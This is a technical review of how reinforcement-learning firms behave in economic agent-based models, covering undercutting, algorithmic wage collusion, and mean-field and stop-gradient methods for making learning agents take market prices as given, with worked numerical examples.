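*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing model with 1,000 workers, 20 machinery makers, a bank and 100 consumer-goods firms. It replaces between 1 and 20 of these consumer-goods firms with agents that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each situation. Each agent observes how its price compares with the market average and how its output compares with demand, then adjusts its price and planned output. Its reward is profit after inflation, or −100 if it goes bankrupt.

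The other firms see the same two signals, so the learner has no advantage in information. They respond with a fixed rule:

| Firm's own price | Demand met or exceeded output | Goods left unsold |
|---|---|---|
| Below the market average | Raise price | Cut output |
| At or above the average | Raise output | Cut price |

Shoppers follow a rule too. Each one visits z consumer-goods firms at random and buys from the cheapest. A shopper with money left over, for instance because the cheapest firm has sold out, moves on to the next cheapest. A higher z means more competition, because shoppers compare more prices.

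With z = 2, a lone learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices. With z = 5, it kept its price just below its rivals' and sold much more than they did. Its behavior changed abruptly at a z of about 3.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the best strategy can switch so suddenly. Suppose each shopper has 100 to spend, any cheaper firm has a 30 per cent chance of being sold out, and a firm that undercuts its rivals keeps 10 of every 100 it takes. A firm with a very high price gets a shopper's money only if every other firm the shopper visits has sold out, but it keeps nearly all of that money because it makes so few goods.

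| Firms each shopper visits | Chance that all the others have sold out | Profit per visitor, very high price | Profit per visitor, undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | about 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 9% | about 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.8% | about 0.8 | 10 |

The high-price strategy also depends on how shoppers spend their remaining money. The buying rule that Brusatin and colleagues describe has no maximum price, so a shopper with 30 left spends it all whether that buys thirty items or one. Raising the price therefore leaves the firm's revenue unchanged and reduces its costs, so the firm never has a reason to stop raising it. Some ability to raise prices is plausible when customers compare only two sellers, but unlimited ability is not, because real customers would eventually go without. A builder could give shoppers a maximum price and retrain the learner to see how much of its gain remains.

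Such a price might also distort the rivals' behaviour. If the program gives every firm equal weight in the average, a learner charging ten times the usual price raises the average by 9 per cent. Most rivals' prices would then be below the average, where their rule never allows a cut. Recording rivals' prices with and without the learner would show whether this happens.

Undercutting exploits a different weakness. With z = 5, the cheapest firm gets the first chance to sell to 5 per cent of shoppers, five times an average firm's market share. A capable rival would respond, but the rule-followers compare their prices only with the average, and one firm charging 5 per cent less lowers a simple average of 100 prices by 0.05 per cent. A rival already priced below average reacts to lost customers by shrinking. The learner can therefore take sales without starting a price war. In the runs that Brusatin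 and colleagues show, a rule-following firm's sales sometimes drop suddenly to zero, a sign of bankruptcy, while the learner's stay high.

The lone learner's success also shows that a rule-follower could earn more by behaving differently. Putting one learner among 99 rule-followers is a test for profitable deviations, much like one that Rawat describes. The original model was never meant to be an equilibrium, since its designers wanted firms with limited rationality. But the learner's extra profit does not measure market power when some of it comes from competing against firms that do badly.

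### What happens with several learners

Brusatin and colleagues next trained several learners at once, with z fixed at 5. In one version, all the learners shared and updated the same table. One or two learners still undercut their rivals, but groups of three or more charged roughly the market price and produced moderate amounts, and their average profit fell sharply. Brusatin and colleagues argue that competition among the learners left the learners no power over prices. They call this "perfect competition", a term they admit they are stretching.

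The figures for three learners don't fit that explanation well. A shopper who visits one of three learners has only about an 8 per cent chance of also visiting another, so the learners rarely compete for the same customer. When three learners each had their own table instead of sharing one, they continued to undercut and earned far more. Undercutting was therefore still profitable with three learners, and the shared table somehow kept them from settling on it. A firm that charges the market price is not necessarily a price-taker, because it may have failed to find a better policy.

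Brusatin and colleagues attribute the three separate learners' success to "subtle tacit coordination". To test this, a researcher could freeze two of them and retrain the third from scratch. If the third went back to undercutting, each firm's policy would be a good response to the others', and the result would not require coordination.

In larger groups, separate learners adopted different strategies. With four learners, some undercut the market price and others followed it. With 15, others charged very high prices, although a lone learner would not choose that strategy at z = 5. One possible reason is that shoppers more often found the cheaper firms sold out. In the invented example, if the chance of this rose from 30 to 60 per cent, a firm with a very high price would earn about 13 per visitor at z = 5, compared with 10 from undercutting.

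The way learners store what they have learned also affects the whole economy. With any number of learners, total output was higher than in the original model. But output became less stable when learners undercut their rivals and more stable when learners sharing a table followed the market price. A researcher who used only the shared table might conclude that more rational firms stabilise an economy. That result, however, depends on a programming choice, and real competing firms do not normally learn from a common record of everyone's profits.

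Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning*, again find that three strategies emerge when learners share a table and that separate learners split into groups and earn more. The two papers share three authors and a similar design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be. The later paper adds a theoretical model that relates the best pricing strategy to the intensity of competition between learning and rule-following firms.

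Delli Gatti and colleagues report that output and volatility are both non-monotonic in the share of learning firms, so adding learners can raise or lower either one, depending on how many there already are. This revises the conclusion of Brusatin and colleagues that more learning firms always increase total output. There were signs of this in the earlier results, where output with a shared table was highest with 7, 10 or 15 learners, not with 20.

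The names of the strategies have changed too. "Perfect competition" is now "quasi-perfect competition", which is more accurate, but undercutting, formerly "dumping", is now "predatory pricing". Predatory pricing normally means giving up profit now to drive rivals out and earn more later. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) notes that economists disagree about whether firms that all respond optimally would ever do this. The lone learner in the 2024 paper earned high profits while undercutting, so it may not have been giving up any. Retraining it to value only the profit from its next sales could test this. If it still undercuts, then undercutting is profitable even without any later benefit from bankrupting its rivals.

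### Separating market power from weak rivals

A small example shows how much of a learner's profit can come from a rival's fixed rule. Two firms make the same product at a cost of 6 per unit, and the price is 30 minus their total output.

| Behaviour | Learner's output | Rival's output | Price | Learner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms take the price as given | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Each firm responds optimally to the other's output | 8 | 8 | 14 | 64 |
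| Rival adjusts its output to keep the price at 18 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 144 |

Against a capable rival, the learner earns 64 from its influence on the price. The rival whose rule is to keep the price at 18 cuts its output whenever the learner expands, until the rival sells nothing and the learner earns 144. The additional 80 comes from exploiting that rule and would disappear if the rival began to respond optimally.

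A builder can attempt the same division in a large simulation by training the learner against the original rule-followers, then letting the rivals learn too and measuring the learner's profit again. The drop in profit estimates how much of it depended on the rivals' fixed rules. Dwarakanath and colleagues' method suits this because it trains one agent at a time against the others' current strategies. Training 99 rivals may take too much computation, but it would be informative even to make a simple improvement to the rule-followers, such as having them react to the cheapest competitor instead of the average price. The comparison can fail if the rivals learn to keep prices high together, since the original learner's profit might then rise.

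Some of the gain may come from matching output to demand better than the rule does, rather than from market power or exploitation. A firm that does this wastes fewer goods, even if it has no effect on anyone else. Forcing the learner to charge the average price and letting it choose only its output would give a rough estimate of this part.

Brusatin and colleagues' experiments don't fully separate error from finding. Much of the lone undercutter's gain probably comes from rivals that never respond to its prices. As the number of learners grew, those learning separately kept earning more than those sharing a table, but even with 20 learners, there were still 80 rule-followers to exploit. The high prices at z = 2 come partly from limited comparison shopping, which is a genuine source of market power, and partly from customers who will pay any price.

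A policy that one firm learned among rule-following firms also does not show how the economy would work if many firms adopted it. One firm can gain customers by charging less than the average, but all firms cannot do so at once. If half of them copied the lone undercutter, the simulation would test how well its policy copes with conditions that were absent from its training. To find out what firms do after learning to compete with one another, a researcher has to train them together, as Brusatin and colleagues did with up to 20 learners.

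### When the algorithm determines the wage

When the rivals learn too, an agent has no fixed rules to exploit, but the outcome can depend on details of the learning algorithm. In *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms*, Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2023) simulated two firms competing for 104 workers. Each worker produces 30. Workers prefer some tasks to others, so a firm that pays slightly less than its competitor still keeps some of its workers.

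The model has two natural benchmarks for the wage. One is the wage in a Nash equilibrium, where each firm's wage is its best response to the other's. The other is the collusive wage, which maximises the firms' combined profit. The table also includes the price-taking wage. The profits in the table are calculated from the model's equations.

| Outcome | Wage | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 30 | 0 |
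| Nash equilibrium | 19.6 | 541 |
| Collusion | 5.2 | 1,290 |

Everyone works in all three cases, so lower wages transfer income from workers to firms without reducing output. The Nash wage of 19.6 is already about a third below the 30 that a worker produces, because each firm uses its own market power. If this were a study of competitive equilibrium, that wage would be an error, even though neither firm is colluding. The firms could not have learned to pay 30, because the program capped their offers at 23.6.

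Both firms used a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible wage with a neural network instead of a table. This algorithm normally uses experience replay, where each update draws on a random sample of past experience, in this case 32 of the last 100,000 periods. Dawid and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with replay and 100 times without it, when the firms learned only from the latest period. With replay, wages settled near 19.6 in the vast majority of runs. Without replay, they ended well below that level in every run and close to 5.2 in most.

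A firm could still learn properly on its own with replay switched off. When Dawid and colleagues made workers' preferences so strong that the firms no longer competed for the same people, the algorithm found the most profitable wage both with and without replay. The two versions differed only when two learners affected each other. Testing an algorithm on a one-firm problem with a known answer is a sensible start, but it doesn't show how the algorithm will behave against a copy of itself.

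The firms also colluded when they could not see each other's wages. Standard theory explains collusion by the threat of punishment, but a firm can't easily punish a wage increase it does not observe. This suggests that the low wages came from how the two algorithms learned together. Tran and Yu found similar restraint in trading programs that did not react to one another.

The effect of replay persisted across changes to the learning rate, the speed at which exploration declined and the number of layers in the network. However, wages also depended on the size of the memory and on how often the deep Q-network refreshed the second copy of itself that it uses to calculate learning targets. When the memory was small, frequent refreshing led to Nash wages and infrequent refreshing led to lower ones.

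Dawid and colleagues concluded that regulators could use features such as replay to judge whether an algorithm was likely to collude. Their later study of firms that set product prices, *Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2024), weakens the case for this advice. Without replay, two firms captured on average 96 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion. With replay, profits were still above the Nash level in the smallest markets, but the extra profit fell almost to zero with five firms. The number of competitors in these markets was a better predictor of the outcome than the use of replay.

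The error-or-finding rule applies separately to the two parts of the wage reduction. The fall from 30 to 19.6 is a finding, because the study is about employers with market power and such employers plausibly exist on these platforms. Dawid and colleagues cite evidence that about 10 per cent of employers post roughly 98 per cent of the tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The further fall to 5.2 is a finding about how one version of an algorithm behaves when it interacts with copies of itself. To treat it as a prediction about wages, a researcher would need evidence that employers use algorithms that behave the same way, but Dawid and colleagues describe the algorithms firms use as a black box.

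## Making the agent take market conditions as given

A study that requires price-taking must keep the agent from profiting from its effect on the market, while still letting the market respond to what firms do. Replaying a fixed wage prevents that profit but also prevents the market from responding. Two methods meet both requirements. Mean-field iteration holds market conditions fixed while the agent trains and updates them between rounds of training. With a stop-gradient, prices respond throughout training, but the learning algorithm treats them as constants when it improves the policy.

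### Mean-field iteration

Chen and Zhang corrected their labour-market simulation with the first method, which has four steps.

1. Guess market tightness, θ.
2. Train the agent with tightness fixed at the guess.
3. Simulate a population of firms that all follow the trained policy, and calculate the tightness they produce.
4. Move the guess to that figure, or part of the way towards it, and return to step 2 until the two agree.

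When they agree, the outcome is a competitive equilibrium.

During step 2, the firm's reward is still f(l) − w(l, θ)l − cv and its workforce still grows by q(θ)v, but tightness θ is now a constant in both expressions. The wage still depends on the firm's own workforce l, so the firm can lower pay by hiring more, as the benchmark firm does. Unemployed workers' income should also be held constant and revised only between rounds, because a firm that can change it hires too much.

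The table works through three rounds with Chen and Zhang's parameters, moving the guess halfway each time. It assumes that training always finds the exact best policy and that unemployed income stays at its benchmark level. The convergence figures in this section are calculated from the published parameters, and Chen and Zhang do not report them.

| Round | Tightness in training | Workforce the firm chooses | Vacancies it posts | Tightness if all firms post that many | Next guess |
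|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.0216 | 0.595 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.942 | 0.0251 | 0.763 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.966 | 0.0255 | 0.779 | 0.780 |

The first guess for tightness is 1. At that level labour is expensive, so the firm chooses a small workforce, which it can maintain with 0.0216 vacancies. If every firm posted that many, tightness would be only 0.595. The first guess was therefore too high, and the next one is halfway between 1 and 0.595.

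How step 3 is calculated can determine whether the method works. The figures in the table come from passing the posted vacancies through the matching function and letting unemployment adjust. Someone could instead reuse the original simulation's code, which divides vacancies by one minus the trained firm's own workforce. In round 2, that gives 0.0251/0.058, or 0.43, instead of 0.763. The half-way guess would then be about 0.62, at which the firm wants a quarter more workers than the economy has, and the next calculation of unemployment gives a negative number.

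Both calculations give a tightness of 0.78 at the equilibrium, so checking the code there would not reveal the problem. The second is sensitive to small errors because, with benchmark unemployment at only 3.3 per cent, a 1 per cent change in the workforce changes unemployment by about 30 per cent. If imperfect training left the firm's workforce and vacancies 1 per cent too low, the first calculation would give 0.77 and the second 0.60.

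The program also needs to let the trained firm's workforce exceed 1, the labour force per firm. The trained firm represents one small firm, which can employ more workers than average, and at a guess of 0.595 it would choose a workforce of 1.3. Capping its workforce at 1 hides how far the guess is from equilibrium.

### When the iteration converges

Write Ψ(θ) for the tightness that firms produce after training at θ. An equilibrium is a fixed point, where Ψ(θ) = θ. Repeated updating is certain to reach it if Ψ is a contraction, meaning that for any two guesses

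|Ψ(θ₁) − Ψ(θ₂)| ≤ L|θ₁ − θ₂|, with L below 1.

Each round then multiplies the remaining error by at most L, so after k rounds at most L^k of the original error is left. The same condition guarantees that there is only one fixed point.

Chen and Zhang split L into two factors. L₁ limits how much the best policy changes when tightness changes, and L₂ limits how much tightness changes when the policy does. By their theorem, the iteration converges if L₁L₂ is below 1. They assume this condition and do not prove it for their neural networks, which they describe as analytically intractable. In place of a proof, they cite the smoothness of the production and matching functions, DDPG's gradual network updates, and the convergence they observed.

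The first assumption has a technical problem as written. The theorem measures the distance between policies by total variation, which is at its maximum whenever two deterministic policies choose different actions, however small the difference. DDPG learns deterministic policies, so a tiny change in tightness can produce the maximum distance. Another measure of distance could fix this, but the size of L would still need checking.

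Near the equilibrium, L is the steepness of Ψ, which can be calculated for a firm that responds exactly. When tightness is calculated as in the table, the slope is about −0.95, so the condition only just holds. Without the half-steps, a first guess of 1.00 leads to 0.60, then 0.97, then 0.62, and the swings die out slowly. With the firm's own workforce in the denominator, the slope is about −35 and the guesses diverge.

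If each update moves a fraction s of the way to the new value, the slope changes from Ψ′ to 1 − s + sΨ′. With s = 0.5, a slope of −0.95 becomes about 0.03, which is why the iterations in the table converge so fast. With a slope of −35, they converge only if s is below about 0.055.

Chen and Zhang's iteration may have settled because their agent adjusts only partly to each new guess. Each round of training lasts 50 episodes of 200 steps, or 10,000 steps, while the replay memory holds 100,000. Unless the program empties the memory between rounds, the agent learns from a mixture of the last ten guesses. Partial adjustment has much the same effect as a small s. But tightness could also hold steady because the agent has stopped adapting, so a builder should train for longer at the final guess and check whether the policy changes.

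In the fully corrected run, average tightness over five repetitions settled near the benchmark of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for the uncorrected agent. The agent also learned to post vacancies so that tightness falls as unemployment rises, and its policy passes close to the equilibrium, where unemployment is 3.3 per cent and tightness is 0.78. This is good evidence that the agent no longer restrains hiring to slacken the market, but weaker evidence that fixing tightness alone is enough to recover the benchmark, because the run also raised the firm's cost per vacancy to adjust for discounting.

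### Updating the market during training

Training to completion for every guess is slow. Angiuli and colleagues instead update the policy and the population summary together, at different rates. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (2024) gives rates that produced the competitive and the cooperative solution in its numerical tests:

| Solution learned | Learning rate of the action values | Learning rate of the population summary |
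|---|---|---|
| Competitive (mean field game) | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Cooperative (mean field control) | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

For the competitive solution, the agent's estimates changed 200 times as fast as the population, so the market barely changed while the agent learned how to respond to it. Speeding up the market's updates to save computing time risks letting the agent learn to move the market, which the method was meant to prevent.

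### The derivative that a stop-gradient drops

Some algorithms improve a policy by differentiating the simulation itself. They calculate how the reward changes with each number in the policy, a list of derivatives called the gradient, and move the policy a small step in that direction. In the one-employer example, profit is 20L − L²/2 − wL and the wage is w = 2 + L. The derivative of profit is

20 − L − w − L × (dw/dL).

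The last term is the employer's influence on the wage. A stop-gradient treats w as a constant when differentiating, which removes that term and leaves 20 − L − w, the derivative a price-taker would use. The program still recomputes the wage from the supply curve after every step. The next table starts at the monopsonist's choice of six workers and adds a quarter of the shortened derivative to L at each step.

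| Workers | Wage | Full derivative | With the wage as a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 7.5 | 9.5 | −4.5 | 3 |
| 8.25 | 10.25 | −6.75 | 1.5 |
| 8.625 | 10.625 | −7.875 | 0.75 |
| 9 (limit) | 11 | −9 | 0 |

The full derivative is zero at six workers, so an ordinary gradient method would stay there. Following the shortened derivative leads instead to nine workers, the competitive equilibrium. Profit falls from 54 to 40.5 as employment rises from six to nine, so a falling reward during this kind of training doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong.

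The stop-gradient removes different influences depending on where the builder places it. In Chen and Zhang's model, it belongs on tightness and unemployed income. Placing it on the whole wage would have the same effect as freezing the wage by mistake, and vacancies would nearly vanish.

### Structural reinforcement learning

In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a stop-gradient to solve models of an economy with random shocks and a continuum of households that differ in wealth and income. They call the method structural because it uses what a household would know about its own affairs, such as its budget and how its income tends to change. The household learns about prices only from simulated histories.

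The policy is a table that gives consumption for each combination of wealth, income, economy-wide shock and current prices. In each round of training, the program

1. simulates many histories of the economy under the current policy, 512 in the main experiments, finding the market-clearing price in every period;
2. calculates households' average discounted utility along those histories;
3. differentiates that average with respect to the policy, with all prices treated as constants;
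4. changes the policy by a small step and starts again, stopping when the changes become negligible.

Rawat's line-by-line restatement of the algorithm shows that it tracks two distributions of households, one that determines prices and one used only to score the policy. The second starts with equal weight on every combination of wealth and income. Both change according to the same saving decisions, but the gradient passes only through the second. A household therefore takes into account that saving more today makes it richer tomorrow, but not that the interest rate would fall if everyone saved more.

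In this method, prices respond immediately to the policy. Under the same condition, Angiuli and colleagues' learner reaches the cooperative solution. This method still produces a competitive outcome because its algorithm never uses the price response to improve the policy.

Yang and colleagues solved three standard models on a single graphics processor. Run times are averages of ten runs.

| Model | What determines prices | Run time |
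|---|---|---|
| Krusell–Smith | Households own the capital that firms rent | 57 seconds |
| Huggett with economy-wide shocks | Households lend to one another, so total saving must be zero | 75 seconds |
| One-asset New Keynesian model | Firms adjust their prices at a cost, and a central bank sets interest rates | 200 seconds |

The second model is hard for traditional methods because no formula gives the interest rate, and many of these methods search for it repeatedly inside a larger loop. Here the policy table already lists how much each household would save at each interest rate. The program adds up these amounts and picks the rate at which the total is zero. The same model took 39 seconds when the interest rate was fixed in advance, so finding the equilibrium less than doubled the run time.

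In one of several accuracy checks that Yang and colleagues report, the interest rate was set outside the model, and the learned policies were almost indistinguishable from those of value function iteration, a trusted conventional method. This shows that the optimiser works, but households in that test had no price to influence. In the Huggett model, total saving differed from zero by an average of 0.0000044, and in the New Keynesian model, demand for bonds differed from supply by an average of 0.22 per cent. These results show that markets clear, but the program clears the market under any policy, so markets would also clear if households had learned to act as a cartel.

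The most relevant check that the agent takes prices as given is a comparison with DeepHAM, an earlier deep-learning method for finding the competitive solution of the Krusell–Smith model. Given the same shocks, the two methods produced nearly identical paths of consumption and capital. A more direct test of the stop-gradient's effect would be to remove it and measure how much the policy changes.

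The households have less information than economists usually assume. Future prices depend on the whole distribution of wealth, but these households observe only current prices. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the result as a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which each household does as well as it can with limited information. The restriction seems to matter little in the Huggett model, since letting households also see the previous period's interest rate hardly changed their behaviour.

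Yang and colleagues choose the initial policy so that total saving rises with the interest rate. Otherwise, the program could fail to find a sensible market-clearing rate. They also hold the distribution of households fixed for the first 50 rounds, so that a poor early policy does not distort it.

### Why model-free learners need a fixed environment

A stop-gradient works only if the gradient would otherwise pass through the price. In a model-free algorithm such as DDPG, the gradient never passes through the price, because the algorithm receives only the reward, which already includes the effect of a lower wage. Marking the wage as a constant in the simulation code doesn't change the reward, so the one-employer learner would still settle on six workers.

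A stop-gradient on the wage would not make a DDPG agent take the wage as given, even though DDPG uses gradients to improve its actor. Those gradients pass through the critic, a network fitted to past rewards. If the agent's actions moved the wage while it collected those rewards, the critic's estimates already include that effect, and there is no separate wage term to remove.

For these learners, the environment itself has to hold market conditions fixed. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026) use both approaches in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*. Their method extends the one by Yang and colleagues to agents that remember past prices, and its pseudocode places stop-gradients on the population's movement and on the rewards calculated from it. The model-free methods they compare it with alternate between simulating the population under the current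 policy and training individual agents against the resulting path, which an individual's experiments cannot change.

The fixed path can contain booms and recessions, as long as they don't depend on what the individual agent does. As in the freezing test, the agent has to start with an empty replay memory.

The stop-gradient methods converged about ten times faster than the model-free ones in Wibault and colleagues' three test environments. They calculate the average result of each individual's choices exactly instead of estimating it from random samples, and they don't need separate simulations of individual agents. But to use them, a builder must be able to write down how an individual's situation changes and differentiate the result. Someone working with a large existing simulator will usually have to hold the environment fixed instead.

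### Checks after training

The first check is whether the market condition used in training matches the one the trained population produces. In Chen and Zhang's model, the builder would simulate the final policy from several starting levels of employment and compare the resulting tightness with the last guess, using the calculation in the table above.

A second check is exploitability, which measures regret for one member of the population who is too small to affect the market:

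exploitability = J(best reply, population's policy) − J(population's policy, population's policy).

J is the expected return of an individual who follows the first policy while everyone else follows the second. If exploitability is zero, the policy is a price-taker's best choice.

Average return is no substitute. Rawat reran the two stop-gradient methods, one with memory and one without, on a test problem that rewards agents for staying near the crowd.

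| Method | Average return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | −1,021 | 87 |
| With memory | −1,187 | 60 |

The method with the lower return was closer to equilibrium by this measure. The two populations followed different paths, so they earned their returns under different conditions. Exploitability was also very sensitive to the learning rate. For the method with memory, it was 797 at a rate ten times higher and 1,316 at a rate ten times lower.

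Low exploitability doesn't guarantee accurate market conditions, especially where profit changes little near the best choice, as in Chen and Zhang's model. Wibault and colleagues found that agents with and without memory had similar exploitability in a version of the Krusell–Smith model. Yet only those with memory learned to spend their wealth as the simulation neared its end, which pushed wages down and interest rates up. A builder should therefore compare employment, wages and tightness with the benchmark, in addition to measuring exploitability.

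You can also quickly test a stop-gradient in the code by changing the policy slightly, letting prices respond, and dividing the change in reward by the change in the policy. Then you compare this ratio with the derivative that the program reports. At nine workers in the one-employer example, the ratio should be about −9 and the reported derivative should be 0. If both are about −9, the stop-gradient is missing or in the wrong place.

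### What the correction costs

Fixing market conditions during training can make the market oscillate between rounds. If firms expect a slack market, they all expand, which makes the market tight, and then they all contract. In the one-employer example, this cycle never ends. At a wage of 8, the employer wants twelve workers, but hiring twelve requires a wage of 14. At 14 it wants only six, which brings the wage back to 8. Moving the assumed wage only halfway from 8 to 14 reaches the equilibrium of 11 in one step. Stop-gradient methods are less prone to oscillation because they recompute prices after every small change in the policy, but they can still oscillate if the learning rate is too large.

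Smaller steps do not solve the problem of multiple equilibria. Chen and Zhang's model has only one equilibrium, but they note that in a model with several, the result may depend on the first guess. An equilibrium where Ψ has a slope above 1 is especially easy to miss. For any s above zero, 1 − s + sΨ′ is then also above 1, so the updates move away from that equilibrium even if they start very close to it. Calculating Ψ for a range of guesses and looking for every point where it crosses the guess can find equilibria that the iteration would never reach.

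Repeating the training from different starting points is useful for stop-gradient methods too. Wibault and colleagues do not prove that their method converges. They saw stable convergence in every experiment, but exploitability varied between runs, and they list different equilibria as one possible reason.

The correction also removes real market power. An employer with a fifth of the local jobs has some effect on tightness, and both methods set that effect to zero. In a study of mergers or of a town with one large employer, they would remove the effect being studied. Wibault and colleagues suggest future work on models with major and minor players, in which a large agent's behaviour would be part of the conditions that small agents take as given.

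A builder can still let an agent keep some kinds of market power while removing others. In Yang and colleagues' New Keynesian model, each firm sells a distinct product and sets its own price, knowing that a higher price will reduce its sales, but it takes wages and total demand as given.

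## Whether hiring costs also need correcting for discounting

Chen and Zhang's own equations suggest that when the agent's discount factor matches the interest rate, the original cost per vacancy is already correct and raising it makes the firm hire too little. They nevertheless raised it by 69 per cent in their fully corrected run, because they believe that a learning agent undervalues the cost of hiring. If they are right, anyone who turns a hiring or investment model into a learning problem needs a similar adjustment.

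### The argument for a higher vacancy cost

In the benchmark, the last worker must add (r + λ)c/q to profit each quarter, where r is the interest rate and λ the separation rate. Chen and Zhang argue that a reinforcement-learning agent treats c as a penalty in the quarter when it pays it, and does not spread the cost, with interest, over the life of the job. A job lasts 1/λ quarters on average, so they conclude that the agent asks only for λc/q. The benchmark charge is larger by a factor of

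χ = [(r + λ)c/q] / [λc/q] = 1 + r/λ = 1 + 0.01/0.0144 ≈ 1.69.

To compensate, the reward multiplies the vacancy cost by 1.69, raising it from 0.268 to 0.454. An agent that required λ/q times this higher cost would require exactly (r + λ)c/q.

They then tested each correction alone, with five runs of each. When they fixed tightness but kept the original cost, tightness settled above the benchmark of 0.78. They attribute this to the agent hiring too optimistically because it underestimates the cost of a vacancy. When they raised the cost but let tightness respond to the agent, the firm still held back vacancies to lower wages, and tightness ended far below the benchmark. Only the runs with both corrections settled near 0.78.

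The run with only the hiring cost raised provides little evidence about discounting, because a firm that can slacken the market gains from doing so at either the original or the raised cost. The case for adjusting the cost therefore depends on the algebra and on the overshoot in the run with only tightness fixed.

### What a discounting agent requires from a worker

The derivation and figures below are based on Chen and Zhang's published equations and parameters, but Chen and Zhang do not report them. The analysis has not been checked against their program because the web page for their paper does not link to any code. Nobody appears to have published a reply to their claim.

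Let m be the amount that one more worker adds to profit each quarter, f′ − w − w′l. Suppose that a firm in a steady state posts one extra vacancy this quarter and then goes back to its usual number. It pays c now. Next quarter q extra workers arrive, and a fraction 1 − λ of them remain each quarter after that. With tightness fixed, the change in the agent's return is

−c + qm[γ + γ²(1 − λ) + γ³(1 − λ)² + …] = −c + qmγ/(1 − γ(1 − λ)).

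At the optimum this change is zero, since otherwise the firm could gain by posting slightly more or fewer vacancies. Solving for m gives

m = (1/γ − 1 + λ)c/q.

If γ = 1/(1 + r), then 1/γ − 1 is r, and the condition becomes m = (r + λ)c/q. This is the benchmark condition, with no change to the vacancy cost.

The agent gives less weight to later profits, which has the same effect as paying interest. A job lasts 69 quarters on average, but an agent with γ = 0.99 values it as much as 41 quarters of immediate work. One vacancy is then worth 22 quarters of immediate work instead of 38. Each of those quarters must earn 0.012 to cover the cost of 0.268, compared with 0.007 for an agent that ignored timing.

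*Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, derives a similar result for an agent that can consume a resource or invest it. At the optimum, the reward from consuming slightly more now equals γ times the reward from investing that amount and consuming the proceeds next period. This is the usual economic condition and needs no separate correction for interest.

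### Where the smaller charge comes from

Chen and Zhang obtain λc/q from the comparison of settled states that they used to diagnose the uncorrected agent. Its objective is

J = [f(l) − wl − cv]/(1 − γ), with l = qv/λ.

This is the value of earning the same profit in every quarter, starting immediately. The factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which v is best, and the interest charge drops out. But a firm in the simulation must pay for vacancies before its workforce grows. If it permanently posts more vacancies at a fixed tightness, it waits about 48 quarters for half of the eventual increase in workers.

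Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* why the discount factor does not affect which policy is best under objectives of this kind. An agent's discounted value, averaged over the states it visits in the long run, equals its average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the same policy maximises both, whatever the value of γ.

However, they warn that common algorithms such as Q-learning do not maximise that quantity. These algorithms favour the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so changing γ changes the problem they solve. In one example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, and it waits only if γ is high enough. DDPG, which Chen and Zhang used, also favours actions with the highest discounted value, so an analysis of what their agent learns has to include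 timing.

Naik and colleagues also point out that if a neural network cannot represent the optimal policy, discounting may not identify a single best policy among those it can represent. This is probably a minor problem here, because the optimal number of vacancies depends only on employment, and a network with 256 units in each hidden layer should approximate such a simple rule closely.

Chen and Zhang's adjustment would be right for an agent that maximised average profit without discounting. For any other agent, the factor that restores the benchmark hiring condition is

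(r + λ)/(1/γ − 1 + λ).

The correction factor approaches 1.69 as γ approaches 1. At the paper's γ of 0.99 it is 0.996, so the cost needs almost no adjustment. Raising the cost to 0.454 anyway makes the agent require 0.020 a quarter instead of 0.012, because interest is then counted twice, through both the discount factor and the vacancy cost.

The correction can also lower the vacancy cost. Chen's *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Search-Matching Model of Labor Market Fluctuations* derives the same (r + λ)c/q by discounting at 1/(1 + r), holds tightness fixed within each run and mentions no cost adjustment. But it combines an interest rate of 0.004 with a γ of 0.99, which implies a rate of about 0.010. The formula gives 0.75, so the vacancy cost would have to fall by a quarter. Setting γ to 0.996 would be simpler. In this model the mismatch lowers equilibrium tightness only from 0.78 to about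 0.77, and the article's results concern fluctuations, so they can't be used to check whether its agent reached the right level.

### What else could explain the overshoot

The algebra does not explain why tightness settled above 0.78 when Chen and Zhang fixed it during training and kept the original cost. The table shows what the equilibrium tightness would be under three assumptions if training found the exact optimum each time.

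| Assumption | Vacancy cost 0.268 | Vacancy cost 0.454 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent discounts as derived above, unemployed income fixed | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Agent requires only λc/q, as Chen and Zhang argue | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Agent discounts as derived above, unemployed income follows its own wage | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Published runs | Above 0.78 | Near 0.78 |

Of the three accounts, only Chen and Zhang's fits the direction of both results. But it predicts an overshoot of only about 0.02, because the hiring charge is a small part of what a worker costs. If the firm's workforce and vacancies were both too high by less than 0.1 per cent, dividing vacancies by one minus its workforce would produce an error just as large. Chen and Zhang plot the overshoot without stating its size. An overshoot much larger than 0.02 must have another cause, even if they are right about discounting.

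If unemployed income follows the firm's own wage, tightness rises to about 1.02, as in the earlier comparison of benchmarks. This could easily explain a large overshoot. But raising the vacancy cost would then lower tightness only to 0.98, while the fully corrected run settled near 0.78. Unemployed income can explain both runs only if something else lowered tightness in the fully corrected one.

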